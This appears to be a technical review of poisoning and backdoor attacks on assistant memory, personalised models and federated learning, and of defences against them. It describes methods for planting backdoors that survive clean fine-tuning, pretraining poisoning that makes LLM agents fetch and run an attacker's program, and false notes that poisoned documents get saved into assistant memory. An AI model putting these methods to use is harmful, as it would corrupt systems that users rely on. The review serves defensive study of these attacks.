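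When assistants managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved the false note in 99.8% of tests on preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 64.2%. For notes meant to change an agent's actions, such as where it uploads files, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%. A saved note matters only if the system later retrieves it. When a separate program chose the notes, the system retrieved them for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. A false note therefore resembles a backdoor triggered by a topic, and a conversation about something else would rarely reveal it.

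When the same program chose the notes, the full attack, from document to changed behaviour, succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations, depending on the model, and in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks. Better instructions to the assistant helped, but not reliably. One set cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 saved false preferences and beliefs to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to those instructions raised it to 64.6%.

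Genuine notes can dilute false ones, as genuine viewings did on YouTube. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), attacks on GPT-4o-mini planted their instruction only 25% of the time when the memory already held correct, relevant entries.

A user can open the list of saved notes and delete a false one, which nobody can do with a backdoor spread across a network's parameters. But Yang and colleagues point out that deleting the original may not be enough, because an agent that acts on a false note may record its own action as a new note, leaving the false instruction in two places. They exposed agents to a single poisoned document or message and followed the agents through later tasks. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable.

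### When the poison leaves the device

In the two-step scheme, a poisoned personal model harms only its owner. In federated learning, the harm can spread to other users because each device sends what it has learned back to the server. The server averages these updates, which weakens the effect of a single fake. A client with 90 of 5,418 traces has 1.7% of the total weight, and one fake is 1.1% of its data, so the fake's share of the whole is 0.02%, the same as if the user had uploaded it to a shared corpus. The fake therefore has less influence than it would in a small local dataset, but it can affect everyone who uses the shared model.

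Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020), in *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, showed that one client can be enough to cause a targeted error. Their system looked for signs of hacking on 247 real computers. Over 24 hours, each computer counted how often one program started another. A server added up the counts and sent the combined table back to all the computers. The system used this table to mark a launch as suspicious if both programs were common but the combination was rare, as when Microsoft Word opens a command line.

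The researchers simulated an attacker who controlled one computer and wanted a suspicious combination to look normal everywhere. They added fake launches of the combination to the computer's counts, using the previous table to calculate how many were needed. The calculated number worked in about half the cases they tried, and 20% more worked in all of them. If one of the two programs was not especially common, a few hundred or a few thousand fake launches were enough, compared with an average of 91,007 launches per computer. The combination was rare on every other machine, so there was little genuine data to outweigh the fakes.

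This model was a table of counts, which is easier to steer than a neural network, and the server did not limit what one computer could contribute. Tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues showed that it is much harder to cause general damage with false data from a few devices.

Remote poisoning could also spread through federated learning. If phones trained a spam filter jointly, hostile emails would change the filter on each phone that received them, and those phones would send the changes to the server. The attacker would not need an account or device of their own, and every update would come from an honest user.

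### One victim at a time

The second premise is therefore false for email, web pages and assistant memory, but much of the conclusion still holds in a weaker form. Where updates stay on the device, an attacker still has to reach each victim separately. Each victim has to receive the email, visit the page, click the button or leave their phone within the attacker's reach. An attacker who poisons a shared model can skip this step, because users install the model themselves.

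An attacker who reaches victims separately can sometimes use the same attack on all of them. A dictionary email, a planted viewing history or a false note can be identical for everybody, although blocking a particular bid or impersonating a particular face requires knowledge of the victim. Xing and colleagues point out that one popular website could expose a great many people. Suppose 10,000 people ask their assistants to summarise the same poisoned page. At the rates Pulipaka and colleagues measured for conversations, between 4,100 and 7,400 of them would get a skewed answer the next time they asked about the subject. People who use the same assistant but never open the page would not be affected, whereas a backdoor in the shared model would be in every copy.

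## Does retraining on a user's clean data remove what poisoning planted?

Retraining on a user's clean data corrects a shared model mainly on the kinds of input that the data contains. It therefore usually repairs the everyday mistakes that untargeted poisoning causes, but it tends to leave backdoors in place because the user's data almost never contains the trigger. Experiments on neural networks broadly fit this pattern, though clean training has removed some backdoors and failed to repair some general damage.

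### A linear model retrained on 90 traces

Take the linear model of the three-tap backdoor again, with one ordinary feature $x$ and a trigger feature $t$. Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues added a penalty on large weights to their training loss, which gives

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(wx + vt - y)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(w^2 + v^2)$$

The user never taps the phone three times while recording, so $t = 0$ in every local trace, and the gradients are

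$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = (wx - y)\,x + \lambda w \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = \lambda v$$

The first gradient pulls the ordinary weight $w$ towards the value that best fits the user's own traces, the local optimum:

$$w_{\text{local}} = \frac{\overline{xy}}{\overline{x^2} + \lambda}$$

The bars stand for averages over the local traces. The starting value of $w$ does not appear in this expression, so with enough training the damage that poisoning did to $w$ disappears. Only the penalty changes the trigger weight $v$. With a learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies the distance between $w$ and its local optimum by about $1 - \eta(\overline{x^2} + \lambda)$, and multiplies $v$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$.

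In the activity-recognition tests, $\eta$ was 0.001 and $\lambda$ was 0.00001, and the program trained on one trace at a time. The researchers also scaled every feature so that $\overline{x^2}$ was about 1. With 90 local traces, the ordinary weight covers half the distance to its optimum in about eight passes through the data. After 100 passes, only about one part in 8,000 of the distance remains. The trigger weight, after the full 1,000 passes or 90,000 steps, has changed by a factor of

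$$(1 - 10^{-8})^{90{,}000} \approx 0.9991$$

The trigger weight has shrunk by about 0.09%. Halving it would take about 770,000 passes, and early stopping would leave it even closer to its original value.

A stronger penalty would work much better in this model. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the same 1,000 passes reduce $v$ from 1 to 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5 at which the model labels a sitting person as jogging, and $w$ ends up only about 1% from its best fit. But the penalty shrinks every weight that the local data do not use, including useful ones. For someone who lives in a bungalow, retraining might remove both the backdoor and the shared model's ability to recognise stair climbing.

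The calculation is only an illustration. A neural network uses some of the same parameters to detect taps and walking, so retraining on walking can weaken the backdoor, but the local data do not push the change in any particular direction.

### Errors that local samples do not correct

Targeted errors without a trigger can last as long as backdoors. If fake samples have taught the shared model to classify a heart-attack victim's fall as sitting down, a healthy user will probably never record a trace that contradicts it. The user's first few walks, however, would contradict a model taught to confuse walking with standing.

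General damage can also outlast retraining. The linear model reaches the same best fit from any starting point, but the result of training a neural network depends on where it starts. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) trained the language model BERT on poisoned emails, then fine-tuned it on clean ones to make a spam filter. Its F1 score, averaged over spam and legitimate mail, was 41.0, compared with 99.0 for a filter built from an unpoisoned BERT. The researchers were trying to plant a backdoor, and the loss of accuracy was an unwanted side effect. In their tests on film reviews, the loss after fine-tuning was usually below three percentage points, so the spam result looks like an extreme case.

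### What neural networks forget

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) proves that enough training on clean data removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount $\sigma$ in every direction. Only the penalty makes the linear model's loss curve in the trigger's direction, so $\sigma$ is at most 0.00001. The proof uses a learning rate of $1/(\sigma k)$ at step $k$. With $\sigma$ at 0.00001, the learning rate would start at 100,000 and would not fall to 0.001, the rate used in the activity-recognition tests, until step 100 million. The theorem guarantees removal in principle, but it gives little assurance that retraining a phone's model on 90 traces would remove a backdoor.

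Their experiments are more encouraging. They trained a network on images, 10% of which were poisoned, then fine-tuned it 15 times on clean images. To imitate data that changes over time, they rotated handwritten digits by a further four degrees before each update, or slightly shifted the colours of photographs. The attack success rate started at 99% or more and fell gradually for all three kinds of trigger, while accuracy on clean images stayed level. Higher learning rates made the backdoor fade faster. An attacker could make it last longer by poisoning later updates too.

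*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that fine-tuning effectively removed backdoors in three kinds of machine learning without making the models much less useful. In *Context is the Key* (2024), a study of image-processing models, users fine-tuned a backdoored model with 1%, 10% or 100% of the available data. More data weakened the backdoor further, and it disappeared on simpler tasks such as removing rain from photographs. Harder tasks seemed to need more retraining or an additional defence.

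The poison rate may explain much of the disagreement. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) planted four kinds of backdoor in an image classifier at rates from 0.5% to 20%. Fine-tuning on clean images removed the backdoors at rates of 10% and above, including Li and colleagues' default rate, but mostly failed at lower rates. The table gives attack success rates for a poison rate of 1%.

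| Type of backdoor | Before retraining | After ordinary fine-tuning | After resetting the last layer and retraining the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100% | 99.8% | 3.2% |
| Pattern blended into the whole image | 98.1% | 82.4% | 8.5% |
| Hidden pattern that differs for each image | 79.5% | 30.2% | 5.6% |
| Trigger on correctly labelled images | 99.2% | 94.8% | 65.0% |

Less poison can be harder to remove, although in the theory of Li and colleagues more poison takes more steps to undo. Min and colleagues examined the classifier's internal representations of the images. With 10% poison, images containing the trigger formed their own cluster, which retraining could separate from the attacker's chosen class. With 1%, the images containing the trigger were mixed in with genuine images of that class, so a small adjustment could not separate them.

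For the last column of the table, the researchers forced a larger adjustment by replacing the classifier's last layer with random numbers, keeping it fixed, and retraining everything below it. This reduced the average attack success rate at the two lowest poison rates from 90% to 15%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 91.8%. Their final method retrains the whole network and penalises the new last layer for resembling the old one. It worked well with as few as 50 clean images, so the data on one phone might be enough for a similar defence. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) also found that ordinary fine-tuning, even with all the available clean data, left the parameters in a region where the backdoor still worked, and that moving them further from their starting values weakened it.

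### Backdoors built to survive

An attacker who expects retraining can prepare for it. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced the latent backdoor in *Regula Sub-rosa*. It targets a class that the shared model does not yet have. Suppose a company downloads a network that recognises celebrities and retrains it to recognise its own employees. Before releasing the network, the attacker collects photographs of one employee. They adjust the network so that, at one of the middle layers, any face image with a small coloured square in the corner produces almost the same internal description as that employee's face. The network has no label for the employee yet, so testing it does not reveal the backdoor. The company completes the backdoor when it adds the employee and trains the last layers to recognise them.

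After retraining on clean data, the trigger worked on 96.6% of handwritten digits and on every test image of traffic signs, faces and irises. With only one photograph of the target, the attack on face recognition still succeeded 92.4% of the time on average.

The attack depends on the company leaving the early layers unchanged, which is common practice because it saves data and computing time. In one test, the researchers planted the backdoor at layer 14 of 16. When the retraining also changed any layer before that one, the attack success rate fell to zero. But clean accuracy fell as they retrained more layers, because the company's dataset was too small to train so many parameters well. The two-step scheme for activity recognition retrains an entire small network, so this attack would probably fail there. It is a greater danger to large models on phones where only the last layers are retrained.

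Kurita and colleagues studied attackers who publish a poisoned language model for others to fine-tune. In their main test, the victim fine-tuned BERT on clean film reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and the attacker wanted any review containing a rare string such as "cf" to be classified as positive. They first tried plain poisoning, in which they trained BERT on a set of reviews, half of them containing a trigger. They tried four different sets, one of them identical to the victim's. After the victim's fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 100% for three sets and 14.5% for the fourth.

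When the victim used a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the attack success rate of plain poisoning fell sharply, to between 10% and 40%, compared with 6% for an unpoisoned model. These settings lowered an unpoisoned model's clean accuracy by two percentage points.

The researchers then designed a backdoor to resist fine-tuning. If $L_P$ is the loss on triggered inputs and $L_{FT}$ the victim's loss on clean data, one step of fine-tuning changes $L_P$ by approximately

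$$-\eta\,\nabla L_P^{\top}\,\nabla L_{FT}$$

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative and the fine-tuning step weakens the backdoor. The attacker therefore penalises negative products while training the poisoned model. The attacker also replaces the model's representation of each trigger word with the average representation of ten words typical of positive reviews. Trigger words almost never occur in the victim's data, so fine-tuning hardly changes their representations, much as it leaves a trigger weight with no gradient unchanged.

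The improved backdoor worked every time after ordinary fine-tuning and 50% to 63% of the time after the harsher version. Adding weight decay of 0.00001, the same value as the penalty in the activity-recognition tests, left the attack success rate at 100%.

Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on which layers it is in. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) explains that fine-tuning tends to remove backdoors from a language model's higher layers. Its attack therefore plants them in the first layers, where ordinary fine-tuning leaves them intact.

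All these attackers control the shared model's training or edit its parameters directly. A volunteer who can only add samples to a shared corpus cannot target a particular layer or replace a word's representation. The results for plain poisoning are the better guide to that threat, and the victim's training settings made a large difference in those results.

### Poison in pretraining, clean data afterwards

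Language-model developers choose data much more carefully for post-training (fine-tuning and the other stages after pretraining) than for pretraining. Post-training is therefore a large-scale test of whether clean data remove a backdoor. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and trained them to prefer good answers over bad ones. They tested four planted behaviours.

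| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived: gibberish in answer to up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the user's private prompt | Yes | Survived: above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models |
| Preferring one product, or stating a false fact | No | Survived: a consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |
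| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |

The third behaviour is a targeted error, such as the claim in the poisoned conversations that HP printers are better than Epson ones. General conversation rarely includes such comparisons, so retraining on it is unlikely to change the model's answer, and any user who asks the question can receive the biased reply.

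Post-training addresses the fourth behaviour most directly, since the clean data contained many safe responses to harmful requests. That may be why the behaviour did not survive. The researchers suggest that the poisoned models may also have been too weak to learn it properly, since they often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier found that backdoors could survive safety training, but they planted theirs by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data.

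Zhang and colleagues tested lower poison rates only for producing gibberish, the easiest behaviour to teach. That behaviour still survived post-training when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and a longer clean training pipeline. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, again with 0.1% poisoned data. Training on clean data then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

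One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company, which could occur naturally on that company's machines. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the malicious command, so the success rate for a single attempt is lower.

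For the largest model, the file-path backdoor succeeded on 92.0% of tasks after the first stage of clean training and on 92.7% after the last. The rare-string backdoor succeeded on 13.1% and then 10.5%. Both rates were low before clean training because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives its tasks. Clean training taught it that format, which enabled the backdoor to work, much as the company in Yao and colleagues' example completed the latent backdoor.

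These results come from documents that stated the rule as a fact, such as a programmer's note that a certain path now calls for a certain command. When the poison was sample conversations showing the behaviour instead, the final rates were only 3.2% for file paths and zero for the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a habit of responding in a certain way, but do not correct a false belief.

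The backdoor also persisted more in larger models. The file-path backdoor ended at 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Lower poison rates sharply weakened the attack. With the rare string and a poison rate of 0.0005% (2,500 documents), the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of tasks.

A person who works at the targeted company would have many file paths like the trigger in their own data, along with the correct commands. Retraining on those samples would directly contradict the backdoor, so local data might work better against this trigger than against a rare string. Hu and colleagues did not test such retraining.

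### How much clean training weakened a backdoor

Souly and colleagues also measured how their backdoors fade during clean training. After Pythia-6.9B had learned to switch from English to German at the trigger, they continued its pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%. How fast it fell depended on how the poison had been spread among the training batches, but the researchers had only three such runs and drew no general rule.

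In another run, the researchers trained the model on five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, then on 995 clean ones. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of the clean training lowered it by about the same amount. The clean training also made the backdoor more precise. At first, phrases resembling the trigger sometimes set it off, but the model soon stopped reacting to them, which would make the backdoor harder to find by chance.

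Fine-tuning eventually had a much stronger effect. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these clean samples, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

Far fewer samples were enough when they trained the model against the planted behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that answered in German after a trigger, using German questions without the trigger and English answers. About 100 of these samples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. Souly and colleagues caution that this backdoor may have been unusually easy to remove, because OpenAI's service probably stores fine-tuning changes in a small number of parameters.

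The two results come from different models and backdoors, so they do not give an exact ratio. Still, a user could plausibly collect 100 samples, while almost no one could collect 100,000. But to choose the right 100, the user would have to know what the attacker planted. An ordinary user retrains on data from whatever they happen to do, and that data is more like the harmless instructions than the German questions.

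The researchers did not test their backdoors against realistic commercial post-training. Their results therefore leave room for the persistence that Hu and colleagues found.

### Small personal adapters

Retraining every parameter of a large language model is too expensive for most phones. A common alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If $W$ is one of the base model's parameter matrices, the adapted model uses

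$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two much smaller matrices and training changes only these. Each user can keep a personal adapter and share the same base model with everybody else.

An adapter cannot erase a backdoor from the base model, because training it leaves the base weights $W$ unchanged. It can only learn to cancel the backdoor's effect, which requires training samples on which the backdoor causes errors. In the linear example, freezing the base model would prevent even the 0.09% shrinkage of the trigger weight. Switching the adapter off would restore the original backdoor in full.

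Souly and colleagues provide some evidence on whether a clean adapter can remove poisoned behaviour from a base model. They trained a LoRA adapter for a Pythia model poisoned to switch to German, first on 52,000 general instructions and then on 2,000 samples that taught it to answer German questions in English. The attack success rate fell almost to zero whether or not they included the general instructions, so the samples aimed at the planted behaviour seem to have caused most of the drop. A personal adapter trained on someone's emails would have no such samples.

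Two papers from 2026 examine the opposite arrangement, a poisoned adapter on a clean base model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant a backdoor in an adapter. Public websites offer hundreds of thousands of adapters made by volunteers, and many people install them after only a quick check. Personalisation can therefore add a backdoor to a clean shared model when the user downloads an adapter instead of training one.

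*LoRA-Patch* (2026) proposes a way to clean backdoored adapters by comparing the adapted model with its base. The researchers measured the internal direction that Llama-3.1-8B uses when it refuses a request. An adapter trained on a clean task shifted this direction moderately, while five backdoored adapters shifted it much more. The user can make this comparison without knowing the trigger, but needs a base model they can trust. If the poison came from the shared corpus, the base model is also backdoored and cannot serve as the reference.

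## What have experiments on personalised federated learning found?

The most direct test of whether personalisation protects users in federated learning is to make one simulated client hostile and measure how far its backdoor spreads into other clients' personal models. Ordinary backdoors spread easily when clients share the whole model, but usually much less when each client keeps its last layer private. Attacks designed for personal models have mostly got past that protection, although they usually needed more hostile clients or more control over training.

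### One hostile client and six methods

Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023) ran 600 experiments on this question for *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*. They divided the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 among 100 simulated clients, mostly giving each a different mix of classes, and a set of handwritten characters among 200. A tenth of the clients took part in each of 1,000 rounds. One client was hostile and took part every tenth round. It could tamper with its own data but not with the training program.

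For three of the four backdoors, the hostile client added a pattern to half of its images and gave them a false label. The pattern was a small grid in the corner, a faint cartoon cat over the whole picture, or a faint wave. On CIFAR-10, the client altered 275 photographs, or 0.55% of all the training data. The fourth backdoor used real but unusual images with false labels, such as photographs of one airline's planes.

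Four of the six personalisation methods share the full model:

- Local fine-tuning is the same as the last step of Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues' two-step scheme.
- Ditto uses a penalty to keep each personal model close to the shared one.
- pFedMe uses a similar penalty but changes the shared model less often.
- FedEM gives clients several shared models, which each client blends in its own proportions.

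The other two methods, FedRep and FedBN, share only part of the model. FedRep keeps the last layer private. This layer, the classifier, turns the network's internal description of an image into a score for each class. FedBN keeps the batch-normalisation layers private. These rescale the signals passing between the other layers.

Methods that shared the full model gave no real protection. Even fine-tuning locally for 50 passes through a client's clean images left the attack success rate unchanged. Qin and colleagues suggest this was because each client had too few clean images and the poison rate was low. Min and colleagues also found that fine-tuning mostly fails at low poison rates. Weakening Ditto's penalty tenfold lowered the attack success rate only slightly and made training much slower. pFedMe appeared safer only because the hostile client had fewer chances to change the shared model.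 Doubling the amount of local training raised the attack success rate by 15%.

FedRep kept the success rate of the cartoon-cat backdoor below 20% and those of the others below 10%. FedBN kept all four below 20% on ResNet-18, the larger of the two networks tested. But when the researchers gave every client the same mix of classes, the clients' normalisation layers became more alike and FedBN no longer protected ResNet-18. The backdoors did not lower clean accuracy under any method, so users could not have detected them from a drop in accuracy.

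### Shared layers that detect the trigger

Under FedRep, the shared layers still learn the trigger. Qin and colleagues plotted the features these layers produced and found most of the triggered images in a single cluster. But the honest clients had trained their classifiers only on clean images, so those classifiers had not learned to give that cluster the attacker's label.

A simplified model shows what the attacker is missing. Let $\phi(x)$ be the shared layers' description of an image, and let client $i$'s private classifier give class $c$ the score $u_{i,c}\cdot\phi(x)$. Suppose the trigger adds a vector $d$ to the description. An image of class $c$ then scores higher for the target class $T$ than for its own class if

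$$(u_{i,T}-u_{i,c})\cdot d \;>\; (u_{i,c}-u_{i,T})\cdot\phi(x)$$

The right-hand side is the margin by which the correct answer led in the classifier's scores. The attacker can influence $d$ by poisoning the shared layers, but cannot directly control $u_{i,T}$ or $u_{i,c}$. If clean images never vary along $d$, an honest client's training gives the target class no advantage in that direction.

Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Bad-PFL*. They took models with poisoned shared layers and trained only the private layers for 15 steps, on data that included triggered images. The attack success rate rose to nearly 100%. When the shared layers were clean, the same training left the rate at around 10%, about what chance would give with ten classes. The backdoor had been present in the poisoned shared layers but had no connection to an output. An attacker who could also get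 a few triggered samples into a user's local data, for example by email, might therefore complete the backdoor quickly.

In tests of full sharing, a backdoor got into separately trained personal models through a penalty that kept them close to the shared model. The backdoor worked about 90% of the time in the shared model and usually 60% to 80% of the time in the personal models. Without the penalty, its success rate in personal models fell to 10%. However, the penalty is also how a client benefits from other people's data in these methods, so removing it gives up much of the reason for taking part.

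### Resetting the last layer

FedRep's success led Qin and colleagues to test a defence, which they call Simple-Tuning, that a client could apply after ordinary federated training. They reset the finished model's classifier to random numbers and retrained it on the client's own images for ten passes, leaving all the other layers unchanged. For comparison, they also retrained the classifier without resetting it. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for models trained by plain federated averaging.

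| Network | Trigger | Attack success, original | Classifier retrained without reset | Classifier reset and retrained | Clean accuracy, original and after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Corner grid | 89.2% | 90.1% | 39.3% | 78.1%, 80.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Cartoon cat | 97.5% | 97.4% | 47.2% | 78.1%, 81.1% |
| Small network | Corner grid | 76.5% | 71.0% | 6.4% | 74.4%, 76.0% |
| Small network | Cartoon cat | 76.7% | 77.1% | 13.8% | 74.5%, 76.1% |

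Retraining without a reset had almost no effect, which would be expected if training on clean data doesn't change the weights that respond to the trigger. The reset erases those weights, and nothing in the clean data would cause retraining to restore them. Results were similar for models trained with Ditto.

On ResNet-18, the backdoor still worked on nearly half the images. One possible reason is that ordinary federated training trains the hostile client's classifier and shared layers together. The shared layers may then represent triggered images much like genuine images of the target class, so any classifier that recognises the class would also assign some triggered images to it.

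After a reset, the classifier starts from random numbers and can learn only the classes in the client's own data, so the model stops recognising all the others. These accuracy figures do not show that loss, because the researchers tested each client's model on that client's own data. Being limited to local classes may also account for some of FedRep's protection, since a client's model is unlikely to predict the target class if the client has no images of it.

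### Filtering updates at the server

The operator of a federated system can also try to remove the backdoor before it reaches anyone. Qin and colleagues tested four such defences on ResNet-18 against the cartoon-cat backdoor:

- Norm clipping shrinks large updates. At the limit that earlier researchers had used, it gave no protection. A limit half as high reduced the attack success rate but also significantly reduced clean accuracy.
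- Adding random noise to the updates gave the same trade-off.
- Krum keeps only the one update that is most similar to the others. It weakened the backdoor, but clean accuracy fell sharply because the server discarded everyone else's work.
- Multi-Krum averages the seven most similar updates. It preserved more accuracy but did not stop the backdoor.

FedRep and FedBN gave similar or better protection while keeping clean accuracy high. The result for clipping differs from Shejwalkar and colleagues' finding that simple limits on updates removed most of the damage from untargeted attacks. One hostile client can plant a backdoor without an unusually large update if honest clients' updates never counteract it.

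Robust averaging is therefore more useful against general damage, but it harms users with unusual data, whose honest updates also look like outliers. In *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) measured this harm and tested whether personalisation could repair it, using experiments with no attacker. They trained one model to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users and another to classify CIFAR-10 photographs held by 100 clients. For the robust version, the server took the median of each parameter instead of the mean.

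| | Next word | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost by using the median | 2.81 points | 11.89 points |
| Gain from adapting the median-based model locally | 2.12 points | 6.34 points |
| Gain from adapting the ordinary averaged model locally | 2.32 points | 2.98 points |

On average, adaptation recovered about three quarters of the loss for words and just over half for photographs, although Yu and colleagues write that it makes up the loss. Adaptation also helped the ordinary model, and once both models had been adapted, users of the robust one were still about 3.0 points behind on words and 8.5 on photographs.

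The gains were still valuable for individual users. Before adaptation, 52% of the Reddit users would have done better with a model trained only on their own posts, and afterwards 19% would. Yu and colleagues suspect that the median had given some of these users so little influence on the shared model that it was a poor starting point for local training. An operator worried about untargeted poisoning could combine robust averaging with personalisation, but the combination has drawbacks even when nobody attacks.

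### Attacks designed for personal models

*BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed how to get past a private classifier. The paper pointed out that when a hostile client trains on falsely labelled images, its classifier changes to fit them and stops resembling those of honest clients. In the BapFL attack, the client trains its classifier only on clean images, then holds it fixed and adjusts the shared layers until triggered images look like the target class. It also adds random noise to the classifier during training so that the backdoor will work with many slightly different classifiers.

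With two hostile clients out of 50, the attack succeeded on 94.2% of handwritten digits, 80.9% of clothing pictures and 58.9% of CIFAR-10 photographs. The best earlier attack's success rates were 36 to 57 percentage points lower. Resetting and retraining the classifier, which had worked well for Qin and colleagues, reduced the success rate on digits only slightly, to 88.7%. Multi-Krum reduced it to 9.2%, but it rose to 70.6% when the attackers limited how much their poisoned updates differed from honest ones.

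Once the attack had begun, the two hostile clients out of 50 supplied two fifths of the updates, because only five clients took part in each round and both hostile ones were always among them. Qin and colleagues' hostile client attacked only in every tenth round, when it supplied one update in ten. When Ye and colleagues had their clients attack only every 16th round, the attack became much less successful unless the attackers also inflated their updates.

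The experiments also varied how many layers the clients shared. On CIFAR-10, sharing six layers of an 11-layer network instead of seven reduced the success of the earlier attacks by more than 40% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Sharing even fewer layers gave more protection but made the model noticeably worse.

Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Lurking in the shadows*, introduced an attack called PFedBA, which adapts the trigger as well as the model. The hostile clients repeatedly adjust the trigger pattern to reduce the distance

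$$\lVert \nabla L_{\text{clean}} - \nabla L_{\text{triggered}} \rVert$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss on ordinary samples and $L_{\text{triggered}}$ is the loss for giving triggered samples the target label. They also choose the pattern to make $L_{\text{triggered}}$ itself small. When the two gradients match, clean retraining strengthens the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues used a related idea, but they adjusted the model to suit fixed trigger words.

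With 10% of clients hostile, the PFedBA attack succeeded between 82.7% and 100% of the time across ten personalisation methods and four datasets. One dataset contained network traffic from internet-connected devices, which is closer to a phone's sensor readings than photographs are. The trigger for that dataset changed 23 of the 115 features, so an attacker would need considerable control over the input. On clothing pictures, the attack still succeeded at least 73.8% of the time against each of four server-side defences, including Multi-Krum.

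Bad-PFL, the attack by Fan and colleagues, uses features that honest clients need to learn anyway. A small network generates a faint pattern that, to the model, resembles the target class. The attacker adds a second pattern that hides the features of the image's true class. Together the two patterns change each pixel by at most about 3% of its range. In the simplified model above, the vector $d$ now points in a direction that every honest client's classifier has already learned to treat as evidence for class $T$.

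With ten hostile clients out of 100, the Bad-PFL attack succeeded on 82.2% to 99.9% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on how the clients trained and shared their models. In a test with a single hostile client, its success rate reached 94%. Local fine-tuning hardly affected the attack. With FedRep, 45 steps of fine-tuning on clean data lowered its success rate from 98.0% to 97.0%.

Part of that success may have little to do with poisoning. The attacker uses the shared model to calculate a new pattern for every image, and inputs with small calculated changes, called adversarial examples, can also mislead models that nobody has poisoned. Cleaning the training data would not protect against them. An attacker could use this trigger only if they could run calculations on the input just before the model receives it.

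*DCInject* (Birhan, Wesego and colleagues, 2026) spreads its trigger over the whole image by altering the average brightness and other broad variations. With ten hostile clients out of 100, the trigger succeeded against FedBN on 96.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs and 100% of traffic signs. The ordinary corner patch also reached 94.9% on CIFAR-10, so private normalisation layers gave almost no protection against either trigger. The trigger's design mattered more when the researchers tried to remove the backdoor with I-BAU, a method that searches for changes that fool the model and trains it to resist them. On one network, I-BAU cut the patch's success rate to 9.5% but left the most adaptable version of the new trigger at 66.4%.

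The table compares CIFAR-10 results for the two kinds of partial sharing. The studies used different networks and triggers, so small differences mean little.

| Study | Hostile clients | Private classifier, earlier attacks | Private classifier, new attack | Private normalisation layers, earlier attacks | Private normalisation layers, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 1 of 100 | Below 20% | Not applicable | Below 20% on ResNet-18 | Not applicable |
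| Ye and colleagues | 2 of 50 | About 23% at best | 58.9% | Not given | Not given |
| Lyu and colleagues | 10 of 100 | 11–74% | 99.4% | 44–62% | 98.7% |
| Fan and colleagues | 10 of 100 | 13–28% | 98.0% | 28–59% | 82.2% |
| Birhan and colleagues | 10 of 100 | Not given | Not given | 95% | 96.8% |

Partial sharing looks weaker in most of the later studies, even against attacks not designed to defeat it. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, hostile clients that simply trained on poisoned data got their backdoor past FedRep's private classifiers 59.8% of the time. Hostile clients were ten times as large a share of the total as Qin and colleagues had assumed, and their trigger covered a sixteenth of the picture, in the centre. Qin and colleagues' low figures may therefore hold only when very few clients are hostile.

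The number of hostile clients does not fully explain why results differ between studies. Simple attacks on FedBN were far more successful in Birhan and colleagues' study than in Fan and colleagues', although both used the same number of clients, the same type of network and the same settings for local training. The evidence on fine-tuning also conflicts. It had no effect in Qin and colleagues' tests, but Fan and colleagues found that 45 steps reduced the success rate of one earlier attack on FedBN from 59.5% to 18.4%. The two studies used different networks, attacks and training settings, and no experiment has varied these one at a time to find the cause.

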